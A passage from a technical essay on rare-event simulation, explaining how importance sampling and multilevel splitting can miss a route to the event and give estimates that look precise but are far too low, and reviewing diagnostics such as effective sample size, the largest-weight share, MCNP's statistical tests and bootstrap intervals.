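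In two other experiments, the sampler did reach the regions it was expected to miss. One estimated the chance that a ten-step random walk rises above a given level. In the rarest case of the main comparison, a sampler aimed only at the main dominating point gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ and a mixture of all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, against an accurate value of 9.51 × 10⁻⁸. About 15% of the probability lay outside the main point's region, but about 0.4% of the draws, or some 40 in a run of 10,000, also landed there. In the digit experiment, about 20% of the probability and 0.9% of the draws lay outside the main region. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their third condition fails for this division of the event, and they satisfy it by drawing the boundary elsewhere. The results show that a sampler can cover neighbouring regions without aiming at them, but they provide little evidence about a route that is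 far away.

When they did leave out a distant and important route, the estimate fell by that route's share of the probability. They changed the random walk so that it could cross the level in either direction with equal probability, but aimed the sampler at only one side. In the rarest case, the estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of about ±7%. This was about half the true value of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. They consider this estimate useful because it has the right order of magnitude.

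They also warn about finite samples, using an example very close to the one above. In standard units their thresholds are 4 and −4.04, and the sampler is centred on 4. The two tails are almost equally likely, but each draw has only about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of landing in the lower one. A run of 1,000 draws will practically never reach it, so the estimate falls short by about 46%. Since k is slightly above 1, their theorem guarantees the right answer only for much rarer events.

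We can compare these cases on one scale by keeping the sampler and the upper threshold at 4 and changing only the lower threshold. The last column is for a run of 10,000 draws.

| Lower threshold | True probability | Shortfall of a typical estimate | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.38 × 10⁻³ | 98% | 20,000 |
| −3.5 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 88% | 94,000 |
| −4.04 | 5.84 × 10⁻⁵ | 46% | 360,000 |
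| −4.5 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 470,000 |
| −5 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 370,000 |
| −10 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | negligible | 30 |

In every row, a typical run gives an estimate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a reported error of about 2%. Bai and colleagues are right that the true relative error doesn't show how bad a typical estimate is either. It is far larger at −5, where the estimate is good, than at −3, where the estimate is useless.

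The size of the error depends on the missed route's share of the total probability, which the error bound adds to the ordinary sampling error. A small share can be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Broniatowski and Caron (2019), in *Towards zero variance estimators for rare event probabilities*, estimated the chance that the average of 100 normal variables with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 1 lies more than 0.28 from zero. The standard sampler, aimed at the upper tail, never reached the lower one and gave 0.01074, while the true value was 0.01120. They present this as a defect of the method, but the shortfall of about 4% is smaller than the ordinary sampling error of their 1,000 draws, which was about 5%. It would be noticeable with more draws.

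### Knowing which route is the main one

Leaving out minor routes is justified only if the analyst knows they are minor. The theorem of Bai and colleagues requires a sampler aimed at the most likely route, and the analyst who centred the sampler on 4 when the lower threshold was −3 had aimed at the wrong one. With an explicit formula, or a neural network small enough to search exactly, an optimiser can find the most likely point and justify aiming the sampler there. With a complicated simulator, the analyst usually knows only the routes that a search has found. Arief and colleagues had this setting in mind, and their warning deserves more weight there than the reassurance from Bai and colleagues.

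The four researchers who wrote the second paper also worked on the first. Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to the usual one, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible, and they say the usual one is safer for other problems. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a given run whether leaving out a route was safe. The analyst can't make sure by adding draws, because their guarantee holds only for moderate sample sizes.

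Automated searches can miss routes in practice. Arief and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method, which starts with an easier version of the event and gradually makes it rarer, refitting the sampling distribution to the most useful draws each time. Their test event had two dominating points and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. When the method could fit only a single bell-shaped distribution, it found only one of the points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was below 5% in most cases. Letting the method fit a mixture of two such distributions largely removed the shortfall.

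They then simulated a self-driving car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the lead car's acceleration. Nobody knew the true crash probability, and direct simulation produced no crashes. Single-distribution cross-entropy and splitting both gave stable estimates. The only sign that these might be too low was that two other methods, which could themselves have missed routes to a crash, gave higher estimates.

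## What happens when a splitting simulation has two routes to the event?

An importance-sampling run misses a route when the analyst has aimed the sampler somewhere else. Splitting can also miss a route, even though its replicas move under the original probabilities and can set off in any direction. The progress score determines which replicas survive, and a poor score can eliminate those on one route long before any replica gets near the event. Bréhier and colleagues showed this in an experiment small enough to repeat six million times.

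### Two channels between two wells

The simulated particle moves in a plane under random pushes. Its energy landscape has two deep wells, near (−1, 0) and (1, 0), separated by a hill. The particle can cross from left to right through two channels. The lower channel leads over a single pass below the hill. The upper channel leads over one pass into a shallow hollow near (0, 1.5), then over a second pass. Each path starts at (−0.9, 0), close to the bottom of the left well. The event occurs if the particle reaches the bottom of the right well before it falls back to the bottom of the left one.

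The strength of the pushes depends on β, the inverse of the temperature. A larger β means a colder system, weaker pushes and a rarer event. As β increases across the three main settings, 8.67, 9.33 and 10, the probability falls from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

Bréhier and colleagues tried three scores for a replica's progress: its distance from the left well, its closeness to the right well, and its horizontal position x. Every run used 100 replicas and repeatedly replaced the one with the lowest score. All three scores look reasonable, and the estimator is unbiased with each, so the averages must agree over enough runs.

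In small batches of runs, the 95% confidence intervals for different scores did not overlap, so a reader could easily have concluded that the algorithm was biased. Occasionally a run returned a very large estimate, which made both the average and its interval jump. With enough runs, the intervals overlapped at the three main settings, but at β = 13 even six million runs were too few.

### The coldest of the main settings

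At β = 10, the distance score gives the most precise results. The probability it estimates is 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, about three quarters of which comes from the upper channel. The table compares the distance score with the horizontal score, using six million runs for each. The ranges in the last two rows are 95% intervals.

| | Scored by horizontal position | Scored by distance from the left well |
|---|---|---|
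| Runs with a nonzero estimate | 92% | 62% |
| Of these, lower channel only | 99%, averaging 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 48%, averaging 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Of these, upper channel only | 0.04%, averaging 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 51%, averaging 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Of these, both channels | 1%, averaging 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1%, averaging 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mean of all runs | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Probability of crossing by the lower channel | (1.8 ± 0.1) × 10⁻¹¹ | (1.6 ± 0.2) × 10⁻¹¹ |
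| Probability of crossing by the upper channel | (5.0 ± 3.5) × 10⁻¹¹ | (4.6 ± 0.1) × 10⁻¹¹ |

With the horizontal score, almost every run gives roughly the right answer for the lower channel, which is 3.4 times too low for the event as a whole. The few runs that use only the upper channel give estimates averaging more than 2,000 times the true value. Runs that end with replicas in both channels are no better than those that use only the lower channel.

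About one in 2,700 of all runs, including those that return zero, uses only the upper channel. An analyst who made 1,000 runs would therefore have a 69% chance of getting no such runs. The other 31% of analysts could also get a poor estimate, because a single upper-only run of average size would raise the mean of 1,000 runs to about 2.5 times the true value.

But most upper-only runs give estimates well below that average. The 100 largest of the six million estimates average 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ and supply about 77% of the mean. (The 1,000 largest supply between 77% and 85%, depending on which of the paper's rounded figures are used.) A batch of 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of containing none of the estimates that large. Because so few runs supply most of the mean, the upper channel's probability is still uncertain by 70% after six million runs.

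The pooled average can also be too high. At β = 9.33, four million runs with the horizontal score gave 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the distance score gave 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The closeness score behaved much like the horizontal one. At β = 10, its mean after six million runs was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, twice the true value, and 100 of those runs contributed about 92% of it.

The distance score is more precise than the horizontal score, but still imprecise. The widths of the published intervals imply that a single run has a relative error of about 3,500% with the distance score and about 70,000% with the horizontal one. Reducing the relative error of the mean to 10% would take about 120,000 runs with the distance score and 50 million with the horizontal score. In the ideal case, 27 runs of 100 replicas would be enough.

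### Why the horizontal score favours one channel

Bréhier and colleagues give the formula for the landscape, so we can work out roughly what goes wrong. The upper channel's first pass is near x = −0.6, and the lower channel's pass is at x = 0. When a path in the lower channel has just reached x = −0.6, it has climbed about 1.1 units of energy from the bottom of the well and has about 1.5 still to climb. A path in the upper channel that has just reached the same x has climbed about 2.35 units and is already at the top of its first pass.

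The chance of a climb falls roughly as exp(−β × height). At β = 10, only about three in every million paths that reach x = −0.6 are in the upper channel. Each of these has about one chance in four of completing the crossing, since it has to drop forwards into the hollow and then leave by the right-hand pass. A path in the lower channel has about two chances in ten million of crossing. Per million paths, the three in the upper channel should therefore produce about 0.75 crossings, and all the others about 0.2. This calculation uses only the heights and could be off by a factor of several, but it gives the upper channel nearly 80% of the probability, close to the measured 74%.

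A run with 100 replicas will usually have none of those three-in-a-million paths. The survivors then continue from points inside the lower channel, where a path can rarely reach the upper one without first falling back into the left well. In the rare run where a replica gets onto the upper pass, its copies advance easily and soon displace all the others, so the run needs fewer replacements to finish. Each replacement usually multiplies the estimate by 0.99, so an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to about 2,460 replacements and one of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1,570.

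The distance score avoids most of this problem because both passes are a little more than one unit from the bottom of the left well, so replicas in the two channels get similar scores at similar stages of their climb. But 38% of its runs return zero. The hollow in the upper channel is at a distance of 1.83, just short of the stopping level of 1.9, and replicas can get trapped there until no copy scores higher than its parent. Choosing the score with the fewest failed runs would be a mistake here.

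Cérou and colleagues give a condition on the score that is enough to keep the relative variance from growing exponentially in the limit of weak noise and very many replicas. At every level of the score, the point that is easiest to reach from the start should also be the point from which the event is easiest to reach. The horizontal score fails this condition at x = −0.6, where the easiest point to reach is in the lower channel but the event is easiest to reach from a point in the upper one.

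The same thing can happen in an engineering model where the true answer is known. Glasserman and colleagues (1999) studied two queues in tandem, where jobs leaving the first join the second. The event is that the second queue reaches b jobs before the system empties, and the thresholds are set on that queue's length. If the first queue is the bottleneck, the second is most likely to overflow when the first fills up and then drains into it. But the replicas that pass the early thresholds mostly have a nearly empty first queue, so splitting concentrates on paths with little chance of going further.

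For b = 100, a numerical calculation gave a probability of 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰, while splitting gave 7.85 × 10⁻³², about 40 times too low. The reported relative error was ±188%, and even the top of that range is 14 times too low. When the second queue was the bottleneck, the estimate for b = 100 was within 8% of the true value.

### How the replicas lose their ancestors

With either score, only about 1% of the nonzero runs at β = 10 end with replicas in both channels. Copying gradually eliminates most of the original lines of descent. In one run that Bréhier and colleagues show, with 20 replicas at a higher temperature (β = 6.33), all 20 final replicas descended from just two of the original ones.

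Some of this loss is unavoidable. In the ideal case, each replacement removes a replica at random and copies another, as in the Moran model of population genetics. According to that model, a run with 100 replicas and a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ ends with the descendants of only four or five of its original replicas, on average.

Losing ancestors does not by itself make the typical estimate far too low. Runs with the distance score also end up in a single channel, but in each about equally often. Estimates from runs that end up in the upper channel average about 2.4 times the true value, and those from the lower channel about 0.8 times. With the horizontal score, runs end up in the lower channel about 2,500 times as often as in the upper one, although the upper one has most of the probability.

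More replicas preserve more ancestors, and Bréhier and colleagues report that with enough replicas, both channels appear in every run. The number needed could be very large for the horizontal score. By the rough calculation above, a run at β = 10 would need more than 300,000 replicas to have an average of one in the upper channel at x = −0.6.

Bréhier and colleagues nevertheless recommend many runs with relatively few replicas, because a computer can carry out the runs in parallel. Their justification applies when the variance depends only on the total number of replicas over all runs, which is true in the ideal case if there are enough replicas and enough runs. If runs with few replicas nearly always lose a route, the average is still unbiased, but an analyst may need an enormous number of runs to see this.

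### Turning one route into two

If the two channels are responsible, the problem should go away when there is only one. Bréhier and colleagues tested this on another landscape, with wells at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and a shape set by a parameter γ. At γ = 1 the landscape has a single pass, at (0, 0). When γ drops below 1/8, that point becomes a hilltop and a pass appears on each side of it. At γ = 0.1 the passes are at about (0.45, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.45). The two routes are mirror images, so each accounts for half of the probability.

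They used the same three scores and added a fourth, (x + y)/2. With one route, the estimates fluctuated about equally under all four scores, even at β = 80, where the event was too rare for direct simulation to produce a reliable figure. With two routes and the same β, the estimates fluctuated far more under the horizontal score than under the other three. This difference appeared in runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 replicas.

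Of the four scores, only the horizontal score is asymmetric between the two routes. It gives a replica 0.45 at the top of one pass and −0.45 at the top of the other. Rarity can't explain the difference in results, since the event was about as rare with two routes as with one. The problem didn't occur with the three symmetric scores, so it requires both two routes and a score that ranks them unequally.

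These are toy landscapes in two dimensions, but other simple models provide similar evidence. Rolland and Simonnet (2015), in *Statistical behaviour of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, examined how the results depend on the score as the number of replicas goes to infinity. With non-ideal scores, the variance peaked where the system went through a transition, and the estimates could converge much more slowly than expected from the central limit theorem. The simulated crossings were also not the most probable ones. These problems disappeared with the ideal score.

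### When the bias is real

A programming mistake can produce a true bias that looks the same in a small batch of runs. Bréhier and colleagues demonstrated this with a particle moving along a line, where there is only one route and the choice of score makes no difference. Because the simulation moves in discrete time steps, several replicas can have the same maximum score. For example, a new replica may copy its parent's highest point and never get beyond it. The correct algorithm discards every replica that ties for the lowest score. Bréhier and colleagues compared it with two faulty versions. One discards only one replica at each step, even when several tie. The other does the same and also allows copying from replicas at the lowest score.

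| Version, with 100 replicas | Mean when p = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Mean when p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Discards only one replica | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Also copies from tied replicas | 3.26 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ |

For the rarer event, the version that discards only one replica gives an estimate that is about 86 times too low on average, even though its 95% interval after six million runs is only about ±4%. Bréhier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to extra iterations, each of which lowers the estimate. They chose a large time step to make the effect easy to see, and it disappears as the step shrinks because ties become less common.

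Adding more runs corrects the average in the two-channel simulation but not in the faulty programs. Six million runs with the horizontal score include about 2,200 that use only the upper channel, and these bring the average back to about the right value. The faulty programs never produce estimates that offset the rest, so more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number. An analyst with 1,000 runs could easily mistake one problem for the other.

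Shortcuts can also introduce a true bias. Simulating a failed path all the way back to the start takes time, so some programs abandon a path once it has fallen a set number of thresholds. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, calculated the effect for a simple queue with 20 thresholds, where jobs arrive at half the rate the server can handle. Abandoning paths after a fall of five thresholds makes the estimate 19% too low on average, while a limit of ten reduces the bias to 0.4%.

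### Where the term "apparent bias" comes from

Bréhier and colleagues trace the term to Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*. Glasserman and colleagues show that thresholds need to be consistent with the most likely path to the event, and warn that even then splitting will often fall short of the best possible efficiency.

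The group's 1996 paper had already shown that the variance rises when paths cross the same threshold with different chances of success. In the two-channel landscape, paths at the same horizontal position can have chances ranging from about two in ten million to one in four.

Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese, in *On the importance function in splitting simulation* (2002), credit the 1998 paper with proving that simple thresholds can produce apparent bias with high probability. Their example is a process that tends to cross the middle threshold in a region from which the event may be impossible to reach, so most of the computing effort goes into useless copies. They recommend approximating the ideal score by simulating the process backwards in time.

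Splitting is still used. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) applies it to pricing financial derivatives, and *Unbiased molecular dynamics for the direct determination of catalytic reaction times* (2025) uses it to study reaction rates on catalysts. The catalysis paper recommends the adaptive version because it makes every stage equally likely to succeed, which minimizes the variance. *Approximating committor functions* (2026) gives a similar reason for using it in molecular dynamics.

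But a simulation can lose a route even when its stages are equal. In the two-channel experiment, the algorithm normally replaced one replica in 100 at every step, so its stages were about as equal as they could be, yet most runs with the horizontal score still missed three quarters of the probability. A better score would help more. The ideal score is also called the "committor", the term used in the title of the 2026 paper. Bréhier and colleagues suggest improving the score toward this ideal between successive simulations. But if all the earlier paths went through the lower channel, they would provide little information about how to score the upper one.

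## Can the data show that an estimate is too low?

Simulation data can sometimes show that an estimate is too low, but they can't rule this out. When a few large weights dominate the estimate, several checks can usually detect the imbalance in the sample. When a run has missed an entire route to the event, the draws it did collect can look normal and pass the same checks.

### Why the error bar shrinks with the estimate

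Analysts usually calculate an error bar from the sample variance. Because the variance depends on the squares of the results, it is influenced by larger and rarer results than the mean is. Under the log-normal law with σ = 2, half of the mean comes from the highest 2.3% of runs, but half of the mean square comes from the highest 0.003%, or about one run in 32,000. With σ = 3, half of the mean square comes from the highest one in a billion runs. In a set of 100 runs, the sample mean will therefore usually be too low, and the sample variance will be too low by a much larger factor.

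L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues note in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean. A method can keep its true relative error bounded as the event gets rarer and still produce unreliable error bars, because estimating the variance accurately also requires controlling the estimator's higher moments.

A single very large value raises both a run's mean and its error bar. Runs without any large values therefore have low means and small error bars, so the lowest estimates tend to look the most precise. Combining several runs by giving more weight to those with smaller error bars makes the shortfall worse.

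### The number of draws needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out how many draws importance sampling needs. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the sampler:

D = average of ln(target density / sampler density), over draws from the target.

D is the same quantity as the relative entropy in Choi and Glynn's analysis. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the weight is fairly close to D for most draws from the target. With far fewer draws, the estimate is likely to be much too low.

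An outcome's weight is its density under the target divided by its density under the sampler, so outcomes with a weight of 1,000 are 1,000 times rarer under the sampler than under the target. Typical outcomes of the target have weights around exp(D), so it takes around exp(D) draws from the sampler to see them.

Suppose the sampler is a standard normal distribution and the target is the same distribution shifted by m. A draw x has the weight exp(mx − m²/2). Draws from the target have mean m, so their log weights average m²/2, which is D. The number of draws needed is about exp(D), or 3,000 for m = 4 (D = 8) and 66 million for m = 6 (D = 18). The weights have an expected value of 1, but with m = 6 and 1,000 draws, their average reaches 0.5 in only about 3% of runs.

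These weights follow the log-normal law exactly, with σ = m. The rule therefore gives the same exp(σ²/2) as the free-energy work, where that number of trials typically produced about half of the true value. So exp(D) draws are roughly enough to get the order of magnitude right, but a precise estimate takes more. The transition is gradual. Among draws from the target, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of m, so for m = 4 the figure of 3,000 could be off by a factor of about exp(4), or 55, in either direction. A criterion based on variance requires far more draws, about nine million for the same m to bring the true relative error down to 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider such figures unnecessarily large.

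For a rare event with probability p, the target is the original distribution restricted to the event. In direct simulation, each outcome in the event is 1/p times as likely under the target as under the sampler. This makes exp(D) equal to 1/p, the number of trials in which we expect one hit. For Biondini's loaded coin, D is about 7.9, so exp(D) is roughly 2,800 sequences, far fewer than the 100,000 Biondini used.

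Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that this theory may not be very useful in practice, because calculating D requires detailed knowledge of the target, and analysts use simulation because they lack that knowledge. Estimating D from the sample doesn't solve the problem, because the sample size limits how large the estimate can be. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, shows that the divergence of n weights that sum to 1 from equal weights is at most ln n, reached when one draw has all the weight. A sample of 10,000 draws therefore can't show a divergence above 9.2, but D was about 27 in the two-tail example, where the sampler missed the likelier tail.

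### A variance test that passes on any problem

A common stopping rule is to keep sampling until the estimated variance of the result falls below a chosen tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for every ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which this test passes with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for any target and sampler, and for any quantity whose mean square under the target is at most 1. But the number of draws needed for convergence depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large, so passing the test doesn't show that the estimate has converged.

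The theorem has limited practical force. For ε = 0.1, its upper bound on the sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether they can improve it. The theorem also uses a fixed tolerance, while people who study rare events usually divide the standard error by the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that tests using this ratio fail in the same way, but have no proof.

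They do give an example where the failure occurs at ordinary sample sizes. The sampler tosses a fair coin 100 times, the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the quantity to estimate is the average weight, which is exactly 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error was large. With 1,000 draws, for example, a typical estimate is about 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value is more than five standard errors away.

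According to Chatterjee and Diaconis, other researchers' results that seemed to justify the variance test show only that the estimated variance is small once the sample is large enough. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary for convergence but does not establish it.

Choi and Glynn explain how the relative version can also stop a simulation too early. The outcomes that contribute most to the mean are often different from those that contribute most to the variance. If a sample is large enough to include the first group but not the second, the estimated relative variance can be temporarily small.

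### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose an alternative diagnostic, qₙ, which measures how much of the total weight comes from a single draw. In each run of n draws, the analyst divides the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, then averages this share over many runs to get qₙ. If qₙ is below a threshold such as 0.01, the analyst accepts n as large enough. Because the share always lies between 0 and 1, no rare, enormous value can dominate its average, and a moderate number of runs is enough to estimate it. The drawback is that the analyst has to repeat the whole simulation.

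In the coin example, the largest of 1,000 weights typically makes up nearly half of the total, so qₙ correctly gives a warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis also tried qₙ on a problem from Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to count the paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without visiting any point twice. In that problem, qₙ was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws, began to get small around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

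They proved that qₙ must be small if the estimate is accurate, so a large value is a reliable warning. A small value is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. They argue that it should indicate convergence in many natural problems, and partly prove this for a family of distributions from statistical physics. But they also give a counterexample, in which the sampler picks a whole number from 1 to N with equal probability, while the target puts about half of its probability on N and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. Every number except N then has a weight of 1/2, and N has a weight of (N + 1)/2. If N is a million, 99.9% of runs with 1,000 draws never pick N. In these runs all the weights are equal and the estimate is exactly half of the true value. Yet qₙ is about 0.002, well below the threshold.

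### Accuracy that stops improving

Choi and Glynn propose a measure called logarithmic relative accuracy. For an event that depends on the average of K random numbers, they let the number of draws grow as exp(rK). If the estimate's relative error shrinks like exp(−δK), the logarithmic relative accuracy at r is δ. They derive a formula for this measure and prove that it equals r/2 for every r exactly when the estimator is efficient in the usual variance sense.

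For less efficient samplers, the accuracy can stop improving over a wide range of sample sizes. In one example, the event is that the average of K standard normal numbers is above 1 or below −1.2, and the sampler targets only the upper tail. For K = 20, the lower tail holds about 1% of the event's probability. The relative error falls to roughly 1% by about 50,000 draws, then stays there until the run includes a draw from the lower tail, which takes about 10²² draws. The reported error keeps shrinking throughout. Direct simulation would become more accurate than this sampler at around 2.4 billion trials.

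This measure helps an analyst choose a sampler and a computing budget, since one who only needs an answer within a few per cent can accept the 1% plateau. But to use the formula, the analyst must know at least the approximate probability of every part of the event. An analyst who doesn't know about the lower tail would calculate the accuracy as if the sampler had no plateau.

Choi and Glynn's theory also predicts that, in their limit, a larger sample never gives a lower estimate than a smaller one on a logarithmic scale. If the estimates keep rising as the sample grows, the sample is probably still too small. If they are steady, the run may have converged or reached a plateau.

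### Effective sample size and surviving ancestors

The effective sample size is a popular summary of how unequal the weights are. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to add up to 1. It is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when one draw has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that it approximates n divided by the mean square weight, with the weights scaled to average 1. A low value therefore suggests that the sample is too small.

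The calculation can mislead because it uses the sampled weights. In the two-tail example with 10,000 draws, n divided by the true mean square is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. But the formula can't return less than 1, and the weights in a typical run give about 1,800. Sanz-Alonso proposes another version, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for cases where the weights have infinite variance. It uses the same sampled weights, so it can't detect a missed route either.

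In splitting, the surviving replicas usually have equal weights, so it's more informative to count how many of the original replicas still have descendants at the end. If all the final replicas descend from one or two originals, they share most of their history, and an error bar that treats them as independent will be too small. But the estimate isn't necessarily far off when the count is low, since even an ideal run loses most of its ancestors when the event is very rare. A high count doesn't prove accuracy either, because dozens of ancestors may all have gone through the same channel. Recording where each surviving line passed at each threshold helps more, although it can only reveal the loss of a route that some replica had entered.

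### The ten tests in MCNP

One of the most thorough sets of checks is in MCNP, a program that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which develops MCNP, lists uses including radiation protection and preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. The program follows particles one at a time, and each particle's history contributes a score to the estimate.

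Shultis and Faw (2011), in *An MCNP Primer*, describe ten tests that the program applies to the result. Most of them look at the last half of the run:

- The mean must not drift up or down.
- The relative error must be below 10%, or 5% for detectors placed at a point or on a ring, and must fall steadily in proportion to 1/√n.
- The "variance of the variance", which measures how uncertain the error bar is, must be below 0.1 and fall steadily in proportion to 1/n.
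- A figure of merit, equal to 1 divided by the squared relative error times the computing time, must stay roughly constant.
- The distribution of scores must fall off fast enough at the high end. The program fits a curve to the 200 or so largest scores, and their density must fall faster than the inverse cube, since otherwise the variance may be infinite.

The program also recalculates the results as if the next history had repeated the largest score so far. A large change is a reason to doubt the results.

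These tests catch problems that the relative error misses. Shultis and Faw simulated gamma rays spreading through iron and measured the dose 30 cm from the source with two detectors, a spherical surface and a single point. After 5,000 histories, the point detector looked much better, with a relative error of about 6%, compared with more than 20% for the surface. But photons occasionally scatter very close to the point and produce a huge score. After ten million histories, the surface detector passed all ten tests, while the point detector's mean and error still jumped, and the frequency of its high scores fell off too slowly.

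The tests can still miss an underestimate. Shultis and Faw say the most troublesome outcome is a result that appears to have converged but is much too low because the run included too few high-scoring histories. *Ten new checks to assess the statistical quality of Monte Carlo solutions* (1994), which introduced the tests, reports trying them on problems, some of which had exact answers. It calls passing all ten a reasonable indicator, but not a guarantee, of a valid confidence interval, because some possible scores may never have occurred.

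The table compares several checks on typical runs of the coin example and the two-tail example.

| | Coin example, 1,000 draws | Two-tail example, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate as a share of the true value | about 25% | 2.3% |
| Reported relative error | about 50% | 2% |
| Share of the largest weight | nearly half | 0.1% |
| Effective sample size | about 4 | about 1,800 |
| Variance of the variance | about 0.7 | 0.0008 |

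Every check gives a warning for the coin but none does for the two tails, even though the two-tail estimate is much worse. The other MCNP tests wouldn't help with the two tails either, because the running mean is steady, the weights in the upper tail have a fixed maximum, and repeating the largest weight would change the estimate by only 0.1%.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and measuring how much their means vary. These samples can't contain a value larger than the largest one observed, so the bootstrap may suit skewed data poorly even though it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

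*Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data* (Mostofian and Zuckerman, 2018) tested it on simulations of two proteins folding. The simulations used the weighted ensemble method, which copies and prunes simulated paths much as splitting does. The 15 estimates of the first protein's folding rate ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 7,350 per second, and the 13 estimates for the second protein spanned 69 orders of magnitude.

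Mostofian and Zuckerman treated each set as the complete true distribution. They drew 1,000 artificial data sets of the same size from it, calculated a 95% bootstrap interval for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true mean. About 2.5% of such intervals should lie entirely below the true mean, but 33% did for the first protein and 34% for the second.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. When you draw 15 values at random with replacement from a set of 15, the chance of never picking the largest is (14/15)¹⁵, or about 36%. If the largest value supplies most of the mean, an interval calculated without it will usually be too low. The real failure rate may be higher, because the test assumes that the 15 observed rates include the largest ones possible.

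Other tests used samples of ten from artificial distributions. When the values were spread evenly on a log scale over 20 orders of magnitude, about 55% of the intervals fell below the true mean. Narrowing the spread to five orders reduced this to about 25%. For all of these distributions, the problem faded as the samples grew.

A Bayesian version of the bootstrap keeps all the observed values and varies the probability assigned to each. Mostofian and Zuckerman recommend it because it gives more sensible lower limits. The ordinary version often puts the lower limit many orders of magnitude too low, since many of its new samples contain no large values. But the two versions have almost the same upper limits, and the Bayesian intervals fell below the true mean just as often, so the Bayesian version is no better for judging how high a probability might be.

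### Different samplers and known answers

Comparing two methods can reveal errors that neither method's own data would show. Choi and Glynn estimated the probability that the average of K exponential random numbers, each with mean 1, exceeds 1.3. One sampler drew from an exponential distribution with mean 1.3, the best choice of its kind. The other drew from a normal distribution with the same mean. With equal numbers of draws, the normal sampler's estimates were much lower. By the exp(D) rule, the normal sampler would need roughly exp(0.5K) draws, far more than it had.

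If two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, and it is probably the lower one because errors are usually downwards. This is only a rule of thumb, since the higher estimate may be one of the rare ones that are far too large. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods are likely to miss different things. Two samplers aimed at the same tail will agree closely, as will two splitting simulations whose progress scores favour the same channel.

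One precaution is to use ordinary direct simulation for some of the trials. In the two-tail example, even a few thousand direct trials would have revealed the lower tail. Choi and Glynn prove that a mixture of samplers has the logarithmic relative accuracy of whichever component is best at that sample size, so halving the draws from the main sampler reduces accuracy only slightly on this scale. But direct trials only help if the missed route to the rare event is common enough to appear in them.

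Another check is to run the method on an event whose probability is known. Analysts can often make the event more likely until direct simulation gives a reliable answer. If we halve the thresholds in the two-tail example, to 2 and −1.5, direct simulation quickly gives the true probability of about 0.09. In a run of 10,000 draws, a sampler centred on 2 puts about two in the lower tail on average, and each adds about 0.03 to the estimate. The results would vary so much between runs that the analyst would notice the problem. This check can also expose programming errors such as the mishandled ties in splitting.

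This check can miss a route that is negligible in the easier problem but dominant in the real one. Suppose a system fails if a standard normal variable exceeds a threshold, or if an independent fault with a probability of one in a million occurs. With a threshold of 2, the fault accounts for about one failure in 23,000, and a test could easily overlook it. With a threshold of 6, it accounts for 99.9% of failures.

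The weights provide another check against a known answer, because the weights of all draws, including misses, should average 1. In the two-tail example, the average is typically only about a half for 10,000 draws. But it would be just as low if the lower tail weren't part of the event, and the estimate would then be accurate. The check shows that the sampler has missed a large part of the original distribution, but not whether the event can happen there.

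### Deleting outliers, medians and logarithms

With a right-skewed unbiased estimator, the high results make up for all the low ones. Deleting a run as a malfunction because its estimate is hundreds of times higher than the others would be reasonable in many experiments, but here it removes part of that compensation. The table shows the results of summarizing a very large number of runs in different ways under the log-normal law. The ordinary mean would give p in every row.

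| σ | Mean without the highest 1% of runs | Mean without the highest 5% | Median, or average of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
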